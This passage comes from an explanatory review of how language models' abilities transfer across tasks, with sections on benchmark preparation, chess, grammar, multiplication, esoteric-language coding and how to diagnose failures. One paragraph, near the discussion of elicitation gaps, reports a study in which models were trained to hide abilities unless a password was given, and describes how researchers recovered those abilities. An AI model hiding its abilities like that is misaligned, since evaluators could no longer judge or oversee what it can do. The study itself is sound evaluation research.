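Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the practice questions of a benchmark called MATH, and another on its test questions. The copies scored almost the same on the test, 74.04% and 74.00%. One reason is that the practice questions closely resembled the test questions, and another may be that reinforcement learning is a poor way to memorise answers. Practice on hard problems also helped with easy ones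 more than practice on easy problems helped with hard ones.

Mehta and colleagues therefore tested GLM 4.6 on outside benchmarks as well:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling one software function | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

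Toolathlon is the most interesting of these because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with computer parts. The model also became more reliable, completing 19 of the 108 tasks on all three attempts, up from ten. It took more steps per task, perhaps because it had learned to check its work. Mehta and colleagues found the broadest gains where the tasks were structured like the training tasks, such as retrieving data in several steps and applying conditions to it. The trained model remained weak at monitoring computer systems and using the note-taking program Notion.

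All of these benchmarks involve using software tools, so the study shows transfer between office jobs but doesn't show transfer from office work to medicine or chess. Surge AI also sells training environments, so it benefits if they appear to teach general skills. In a later Surge AI experiment, training on a different collection of tasks raised a model's score by 17.3 points on new tasks from that collection, 9.6 on Toolathlon, and 5.3 and 3.5 on two other benchmarks. The collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", so even if it contained no test questions, the 9.6-point gain looks more like benchmark preparation (training aimed at a particular test or at very similar tasks) than transfer.

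### Giving every model the same preparation

Preparing models for specific benchmarks can also hide an ability that applies across subjects. If one developer prepares its model for law exams and another prepares its model for mathematics, each model will lead in its own subject even if both would learn either subject equally well.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much preparing a model for a test could matter. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a test during training, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data. They don't regard this as cheating, since the model need never see the test questions. They compared older and newer models in a set of 56 open models, controlling for the computing power used in pretraining. Models trained after November 2023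 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

They then fine-tuned every model (trained it further) on the same large set of similar questions. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, and the difference between the groups disappeared. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gave those models the same sort of lead, and then removed the lead by fine-tuning them all.

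The researchers also found evidence that the newer models had not just memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, these models had no visible advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, so they were apparently better at that kind of question.

On its own, this favours the contingent view, because the newer models' lead came from particular preparation and not from greater general ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared models on each benchmark after giving them all the same preparation for it, to see what differences remained. They fine-tuned each of 61 open models separately on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

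The benchmarks' rankings of the models became much more alike after the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including between mathematics and medicine, where it rose from 0.59 to 0.77. The first component's share of the variance grew from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among models of the Qwen family alone.

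This favours a shared factor. Equal preparation removed most of the differences between the models' rankings on different tasks, whereas unrelated talents for law and mathematics should have left those differences in place or made them clearer. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well base models predicted text written in 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. The models' ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed with their benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. Models that predict ordinary text well therefore tend to learn many kinds of tasks well.

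Part of this shared factor is model size. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with the computing power used in pretraining. Larger models may learn nearly everything better, which would produce high agreement in any sample with such a wide range of sizes. Zhang and colleagues also used mostly multiple-choice benchmarks and excluded six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because many models failed to improve. Both decisions probably raised the agreement somewhat.

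A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), did not need a separate practice set. It trained each model on one question from a benchmark, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. Rankings on two mathematics benchmarks moved closer together, much as they had after ordinary fine-tuning. If this little preparation is enough to bring rankings closer, some of the differences between models without it reflect familiarity with a type of question rather than knowledge of the subject.

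Zhang and colleagues measured what they call a model's potential, which is how well it does a task after training for that task. This differs from transfer. A model might be able to learn law, mathematics and chess faster than all its rivals and still play chess poorly because nobody had trained it to play. The deep view could then be right about how well models learn, and the contingent view about what they can do at release.

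### What small models can show about large ones

Most of the evidence suggests that pretraining on more text tends to improve a model at many tasks at once, even when developers don't target each one. It also suggests that later reinforcement learning helps most with tasks that involve steps similar to those trained, sometimes helps with distant tasks, and can make a small model worse at others. The claim that ability rises mostly where developers focus their effort is therefore roughly right for reinforcement learning but too strong for pretraining.

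It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading commercial models. Hu and colleagues trained each model on a single field, whereas commercial developers mix many, which may push a model toward methods that work in all of them. SPIRAL provides a little evidence for this, since Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 after training on three games and 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone. Small models may also have less room to learn a new skill without damaging an old one. But Hu and colleagues found no better transfer in the larger versions of the models they compared, and the outside tests given to GLM 4.6, by far the largest model in any of these experiments, were fairly close to its training.

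Other differences suggest that transfer could be smaller in commercial models. Base models gained the most in SPIRAL, and every leading commercial model has already had extensive post-training. If the games mainly taught models to use what they already knew, commercial models would have less to gain.

Researchers outside the companies can't easily find out whether training on some tasks improves others. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, so researchers can't give those models equal preparation. The public evidence about leading models therefore consists mostly of correlations like Epoch AI's and a few ambiguous cases, such as GPT-6 Astra's control of robots.

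## Experiments that change the training data and keep the architecture

Researchers who can train their own models can look for the cause more directly by training the same architecture on two different datasets and comparing the results. If it fails after ordinary training but succeeds after training on different data, the failure was not an architectural limit, because some setting of the weights can perform the task and training can find it.

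If a network still fails after its training data is changed, that shows much less about the architecture than a success would. The network may have had too few examples, the wrong kind of examples or too few weights, or the training method may have missed a solution. Making a network larger without changing its data doesn't identify the cause either. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports tests of two older families of open models on multiple-choice mathematics. As one family grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, accuracy stayed at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Marín leaves the cause open. But Olmo 3.1 Think, a later transformer similar in size to the largest of these models, does well at competition mathematics, so transformers of that size can do well at mathematics.

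### A transformer trained only on chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected 10 million chess games that people had played on the website Lichess. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years to compute. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network plays by rating each legal move once and choosing the one with the highest rating, without searching through possible continuations as Stockfish does.

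In fast games on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles that each required an exact sequence of moves. It can't have memorised most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

The network was weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional mistakes more severely. Stockfish, at the speed used to label the data, was rated 2713 against programs. The researchers also let Stockfish choose among moves that all looked certain to win, because the network tended to switch between plans in those positions.

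These results show that a transformer can play strong chess. But the network can only play chess, so the results do not show that a general-purpose model could play as well while keeping its other abilities. They also do not address Marcus's complaint, which was about keeping track of the board. ChatGPT had to do that during its match with the Atari, whereas this network receives the complete position before every move.

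Design still matters, including the number of layers. With the number of parameters held fixed, a 2-layer version solved 54.7% of a smaller puzzle set and a 16-layer version solved 81.3%, but 32 layers brought no further gain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines another specialised network, BT4, which has 15 layers and a separate input position for each of the 64 squares. BT4 comes from a project whose networks learn by playing against themselves, so a transformer does not need Stockfish's estimates to become strong.

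### Chess data in language models

OpenAI has confirmed part of what Karpathy had read about chess data in GPT-4. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves. The games were limited to those between players rated 1800 or higher, so someone at OpenAI chose which games to include. The relevant passage does not give the number of games or compare GPT-4 with a model trained without them.

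Having the games in the data did not guarantee good play. Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because it had struggled in an earlier test to finish a game without illegal moves. They did include an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and gave it each game as a list of moves. It earned a rating of 1755 against programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Outsiders can't tell whether the two models differed because of pretraining, later training as a chatbot or the way testers presented the game.

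In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess to three open language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning on 19,200 puzzle positions. Two of the models learned nothing from a simple reward for finding the best move. A graded reward based on how the network from Ruoss and colleagues rated each move worked better, but every model levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved. Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60–80%. Showing two of the models 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning did not raise this ceiling.

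Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models had met too little chess in pretraining. To check, they gave the original models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. None ever answered correctly. This fits their suspicion but does not prove it, partly because the models had to read and write positions in a compact code that language models handle badly. They also did not run the direct test, which would have been to change the pretraining.

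In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on different amounts of human chess. They then gave the models the same kind of post-training, which consisted of imitating example lines of play followed by reinforcement learning on puzzles. The models were given only lists of moves, never a board, so they had to work out the position from the moves.

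Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.99 at the largest amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, while those with little pretraining gained little from it. These results support Hwang and colleagues' explanation. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

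More reinforcement learning did not always help. On easy puzzles, it mostly made the models more likely to play good moves they already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led them to a correct move they had almost never played before, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The models still had trouble with solutions longer than five moves.

### Teaching a language model from explanations

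A developer may not have to repeat pretraining to make up for missing chess. Zhenwei Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, began with an open 4-billion-parameter language model that solved almost none of their puzzles. Stockfish supplied the solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a short explanation of each, with instructions to reason as though it did not already know the answer. The small model learned to imitate these explanations:

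| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| About 8,000 explanations | About 20% |
| 16,000 explanations | 29.7% |
| 39,000 explanations | 40.9% |
| 39,000 explanations, then reinforcement learning | 48.1% |

The small model outperformed its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% of the same puzzles without help. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same explanations reached only 42.2%, which suggests that data mattered more than size here. Reinforcement learning now worked because the model found the right move often enough to learn from its successes. But OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 76.7%, and nobody outside the company knows how much chess training it had.

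These results are not directly comparable with those of Hwang and colleagues, because the puzzles and starting models differ. Tang and colleagues also made the input easier to read by listing every piece and its square, so some of the apparent effect of better data may come from better input. But within their experiment, the input format stayed the same while the number of explanations grew, so the rise from 20% to 40.9% is good evidence that the training data had limited the model's performance.

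Puzzle scores may exaggerate how well a model understands chess. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) trained a network with 25 million parameters to name the best move in a position, without explanations. After training on 13.3 million puzzle positions, it chose correctly in 81.7% of new ones, outscoring several much larger language models trained on chess. A second copy, trained on about 55,000 positions from complete games, scored 2.2%. Tang concludes that models can get high puzzle scores largely by matching patterns.

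That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the second copy had about 240 times fewer positions to learn from. That copy gave a legal move only 28.3% of the time, so it may have seen too little chess to learn the rules. A fair test would use equal numbers of puzzle and game positions. Ruoss and colleagues have better evidence of a broader ability, because their network won whole games, most of which soon reach positions nobody has played before.

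In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models on whole games of chess. None could beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose moves at random. Extra training brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to much larger ones.

### Nine weaknesses in grammar

Some gaps may take very little data to close, though chess needs a lot. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, looked for gaps in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 transformer design with 124 million parameters. They trained it from scratch for 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text, then tested it on pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of them grammatical. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

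Of 67 types of sentence, the model scored below 50% on nine. For each of the nine, the researchers trained a new copy after replacing 1% of the web text with documents that another language model had written. These read like ordinary news stories, manuals or adverts, but each contained a sentence of the required type. The million replacement tokens held only about 3,000 such sentences. The researchers also tried smaller shares:

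| What the model has to get right | No targeted text | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself" at the front, as in "It's himself that John admires" | 37.2% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 20.9% | 41.9% | 31.0% | 69.4% |
| Keeping "whose" next to its noun | 45.3% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 63.2% |
| Keeping "which" next to its noun in joined clauses | 46.5% | 52.7% | 59.3% | 62.4% |
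| Questions about part of a clause used as a subject | 40.4% | 40.5% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| "There" with "every" or "each" | 23.4% | 13.2% | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8% | 38.1% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| "Who" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8% | 26.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| "Himself" or "themselves" with a misleading noun nearby | 49.0% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

Renduchintala and Bhatia count eight of the nine types as improved and conclude that missing data was the main obstacle for those eight. The scores support this well for the first four. The next two ended barely above chance, and two more improved but stayed below chance. The ninth, which includes sentences like "The boys who like Alice hurt themselves", did not improve. In that sentence, the model has to ignore the nearer noun, "Alice". The researchers suggest that this type may need many more examples or a different kind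 of network.

In the first row, about 30 sentences, each seen 20 times, raised the score from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama 3 70B, a model more than 500 times larger and trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on the same sentences, so a developer could add a great deal of ordinary text without closing this gap.

Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with the targeted sentences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with untargeted artificial text as a control, the scores on several types moved by about ten points. The score for clauses used as subjects rose from 40.4% to 49.5% when they added examples of a different type, "ever" in questions. Adding examples of clauses used as subjects raised it only slightly higher, to 52.2%.

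The artificial sentences also followed the same templates as the grammatical sentences in the test. A model could improve by assigning higher probability to a familiar word order, without learning the rule behind it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test the same rule with different templates.

### A method that misses the solution

Adding more examples of the same kind does not always help. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 solved problems to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without writing anything before the answer. It got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of complete answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

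Long multiplication works column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on for one factor and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on for the other. The total for column *k* is:

total for column *k* = (sum of all *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from column *k* − 1

The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. The middle columns are hardest because they combine the most products and depend on earlier carries. After ordinary training, the network could produce the outer digits but never learned the four middle digits.

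Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer design on examples that at first included the full working. On every pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network learned to do the missing steps internally and answered every test problem correctly. The researchers found that its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results, which the second layer then retrieved.

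Another version left out the written steps but required the network to predict each column total as well as each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. The network could therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training failed to find it, so the limit was in learning. This result agrees with the theorems on what transformers can compute, which imply that multiplication does not need written steps.

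The limit may not hold at every scale, however. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% after ordinary fine-tuning on multiplication. Their own 12-layer network was much smaller.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the input format. When a problem is written as a single line of digits, digits that belong together end up far apart. In a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This shows that an apparently difficult task can become simple when someone who understands it chooses the format. But the network also differs from a transformer in design, so its success doesn't show how a better layout alone would affect Bai and colleagues' model.

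### Facts learned in one direction, and facts left out

A similar failure affects simple facts. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues reported that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that went from B to A. A model might learn who a film star's mother is, yet be unable to name the woman's son. Models could usually reverse the statement if it was in the prompt, so they could draw the inference but had not stored the fact in a form that worked both ways.

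The following year, Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on each text twice, once in the normal order and once with the words or phrases reversed and names kept intact. The reversed copies contained no new facts, so the improvement points to a limit in how the models learn. Training a model to predict text from left to right appears to teach it a link in only one direction, and it needs separate training examples to learn the other.

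Developers can also create a weakness deliberately. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about a hazardous field from the pretraining data. The resulting models knew much less about that field than models trained on the unfiltered text, but performed about as well on other subjects. A model may therefore be weak in a domain because its developers withheld data for safety, rather than because few customers needed that domain or the network could not learn it.

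### What each repair required

The cases differ greatly in what it took to fix them:

| Failure | What changed | Targeted data | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess without search | Estimates from a chess engine | 15.3 billion estimates | Missing data |
| Chess puzzles, 4-billion-parameter language model | Explanations, then practice | About 39,000 explanations and 40,000 practice puzzles, for a partial repair | Mainly missing data |
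| "Himself" at the front of a sentence | Examples in ordinary prose | About 30 sentences | Missing data |
| Three other types of grammar | Examples in ordinary prose | About 3,000 sentences each | Probably missing data |
| The remaining five types of grammar | Examples in ordinary prose | About 3,000 sentences each were not enough | Open |
| Four-digit multiplication | Working that gradually disappears, or a second prediction task | No additional problems | Learning limit |
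| Reversing a fact | A reversed copy of each text | About as much text again | Learning limit |

None of these failures has turned out to be an architectural limit, though the five unrepaired types of grammar could still include one. For a developer, the size of the repair matters as much as the cause of the failure. Adding thirty sentences to the training data takes almost no effort, so a company that leaves such a gap has probably not noticed it. Teaching a model to play chess to a high standard takes a planned effort, and a company could reasonably decide it isn't worth it.

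The successful repairs also relied on existing knowledge of what the model should learn. Stockfish supplied the chess moves, linguists had described the grammar, and Bai and colleagues knew the procedure for multiplication. In a field where experts disagree or cannot explain how they reach their answers, a developer may be unable to produce the right training data even if the network could learn from it.

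## How to find the cause of a particular failure

Testers outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't retrain those companies' models on different data, but they can send prompts, add tools and sometimes fine-tune. By changing one thing at a time, they can often narrow down the cause of a failure. A sensible order is to check the test itself, then look for an elicitation gap, meaning an ability the model has but the test didn't bring out, and then compare familiar and unfamiliar versions of the task. The next steps are to make the task harder without making it less familiar, put the missing knowledge in the prompt, and finally fine-tune on a few examples.

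### Checking the test and the set-up

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests five leading models on 80 short programming problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. The models must solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a strip of memory and change the numbers in it. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. Companies have almost no commercial reason to train on these languages, and there is little public code to learn from. GitHub has 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

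The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run in all directions across a grid. GPT-5.4 had up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. No model solved an esoteric-language problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels.

Sharma and Chopra looked for faults in the test before blaming the models. One of the two researchers solved most of the problems in all five languages using the documentation given to the models. The perfect Python scores showed that the problem descriptions made sense and the grader worked. Every model scored zero in Whitespace, so they checked whether models could output the right mixture of spaces and tabs. The software that turns tokens into text reproduced a correct program exactly. The models failed because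 they kept adding visible characters, such as code block markers, even when the prompt forbade them.

These checks show that the problems have solutions and that the grader recognises them, but not that the set-up was fair. The author who wrote the solutions could run each attempt through the interpreter as often as needed, while the models had at most five rounds of feedback.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, removed that restriction. They gave models a normal coding workspace in which to edit files and run programs without limit, and allowed three submissions per problem. They left out Unlambda, the fifth language, because its interpreter was slow. GPT-5.4's scores changed completely:

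| Language | Best score without a workspace | Score with a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

An earlier trial with tools had much worse results. The *EsoLang-Bench* website reports that Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck, and describes tool use as only partly making up for scarce training data. A tester who relied on that trial alone would have badly underestimated what models could soon do with a workspace.

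GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did well at Brainfuck mainly because they wrote programs to generate it instead of writing it by hand. Opus first handwrote a 1,884-byte program to add two integers, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that printed 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, and that code passed every hidden test. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 of 80 problems solved to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27.

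Success with tools is also easy to misread. The score of 79 is the right one for someone who needs working Brainfuck, while the 29 is closer to how well the model writes the language directly. But the model had to understand Brainfuck well enough to build the generator, so using it isn't quite like borrowing a chess engine.

Prompts and tools can also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to conceal abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without the password. According to a summary of the paper, better prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered the ability in their new type of model. A low score after many different prompts therefore doesn't prove that an ability is absent, although few weaknesses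 in commercial models are likely to be deliberate.

### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of one task

Once the set-up is sound, the tester can compare two versions of a task that require the same steps but differ in how common they are in training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but 23% into a rare form.

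The difference in scores measures the effect of familiarity if shifts of 13 and 12 are equally hard to decode, but they may not be. The alphabet has 26 letters, so a shift of 13 gives the same result in either direction. A model that shifts the wrong way will still decode a shift of 13 correctly, but it will get a shift of 12 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues also varied the hidden message while keeping the cipher the same. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Since the cipher didn't change, missing knowledge of it can't explain the gap. McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to training on next-word prediction, which makes a model favor likely text even when the task has a single right answer, so the failure would be a learning limit.

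Wu and colleagues used a similar method in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their tasks was addition in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, because 7 + 2 makes nine and carries 1, and 2 + 6 plus that 1 makes nine and carries again. Models did much worse on the unfamiliar versions of the tasks, though often still better than chance. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rules.

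These results came from models that answered without much reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Most of the other gaps between common and rare versions of a task had also nearly closed.

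It's hard to see a difference between two scores near 100%, though, so McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded likely messages about equally well from both ciphers, but did better with the common cipher when the messages were less likely. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms, so counting tokens can help find difficulties that don't show up in accuracy. The version of o1 they tested is now more than two years old, and newer models may show less of this effect.

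Unequal difficulty is a larger problem for EsoLang-Bench than for the ciphers. Brainfuck is hard for people too, and Sharma and Chopra say the languages' exotic design contributes more to the difficulty than their rarity. But they argue that difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero, since models have earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and do well in moderately rare languages such as Rust. The comparison with Rust supports their argument, but the comparison with mathematics does not, because a model may be excellent at proofs and still lose its place in a long row of symbols.

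Sharma and Chopra's own counts also fit the scarcity explanation poorly. Models without a workspace solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125 tagged projects, and did best in Befunge-98, which has 86. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving the explanation would require inventing a language with ordinary syntax and varying how much of it appears in the training data. An outside tester can do part of this by inventing a language that works like Python but uses different keywords. If models did worse in it than in Python, that would be much better evidence that familiarity matters.

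### Chess positions unlike any recorded game

Chess allows a tester to vary familiarity by degrees. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, assembled 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The familiar ones come from openings and each appears at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For an intermediate group, they played ten random moves per side from the starting position and kept only results missing from the database. For the unfamiliar group, they scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. They then gave models each position as a line of text and asked for the best move. The share of illegal moves rose steadily as positions became less familiar:

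| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus also made illegal moves much more often in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones. Gemini's rate rose from 0.2% to 51.6%, and Claude's from 2.2% to 72.0%.

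The quality of play fell too. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how much value each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 9 in familiar positions, 70 in intermediate ones and 287 in unfamiliar ones. But unfamiliar positions may be harder to play. Average losses for Lc0, a specialised chess program, also varied between the groups, from 4 to 54. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should play more slowly in an unfamiliar position but not start breaking them.

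This is a good argument, but the groups also differ in how often the side to move is in check, which happens in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, so most otherwise legal moves are not allowed. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check. In the other unfamiliar positions, the lowest rate for any model was 0.9%, and GPT-5's overall total implies that this was GPT-5's rate. Nearly all its remaining errors therefore came from overlooking or mishandling a check, which is a narrower weakness than failing to apply the rules of chess in new positions.

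Check doesn't fully explain the rise in illegal moves. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in the intermediate group to 51.7% in the unfamiliar group. A fairer test would use equal numbers of checks in all three groups. Pleiss and colleagues similarly suggest that future work match rare positions on material and number of legal moves.

Claude's result is also partly due to the test's set-up. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 200 of its 500 answers on unfamiliar positions, mostly before it had given a legal move. Leaving out the cut-off answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. Pleiss and colleagues reply, correctly, that Claude had ignored an instruction to answer briefly, but a test of whether a model can follow the rules of chess should let it finish its answers.

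Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mostly amplifies memorised knowledge, because each extra thousand tokens brought a smaller relative improvement in unfamiliar positions. But in their tests, reasoning also cut GPT-5's illegal moves in randomly generated positions from 65.0% to 12.4%, which fits this interpretation badly because the model can hardly have memorised those positions. We would also expect smaller improvements per token if unfamiliar positions take longer to work out.

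### Making a familiar task harder

The opposite comparison keeps the task familiar and makes it harder, for example by giving a model a longer list of chess moves to follow. Scores normally fall as a task gets longer because errors accumulate, so a decline alone doesn't indicate a limit. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. A much steeper decline than accumulated errors would cause suggests that the model can't sustain the method, which points toward a limit.

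Even this comparison doesn't completely separate familiarity from difficulty, since long sums and long games are also rarer in training text than short ones. Perfect scores also make it hard to compare difficulty across levels. Without a workspace, GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 20 easiest Befunge-98 problems and none of the 60 harder ones. Models solved every problem in Python, which shows that they knew the algorithms but doesn't show how much harder the upper levels are.

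### Supplying the missing knowledge

If a model fails because it lacks certain facts, putting them in the prompt should help. Sharma and Chopra gave every model full documentation for each language. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. An earlier abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new.

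The effect of adding information to a prompt seems to depend on how close that information is to something the model knows. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Michael Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. If a prompt with the missing facts solves the problem, the tester can conclude that the model lacked those facts and could use them. If it doesn't, the failure doesn't establish an inherent limit, because the model may only lack practice, like a person who has just read the rules of chess.

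Sharma and colleagues tried giving three weaker models the strategy that had worked for the strongest ones. In one version the models received written advice to build a generator, reuse its parts and test locally. In another they also received a small library of Python code for building Brainfuck programs, without solutions to any of the test problems. The number of problems solved, out of 80, was:

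| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the library but could not build it from a description. Haiku could do neither. A tester who tried only written advice would have put all three models in the same category. But the library does part of the task for the model, so a high score with it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

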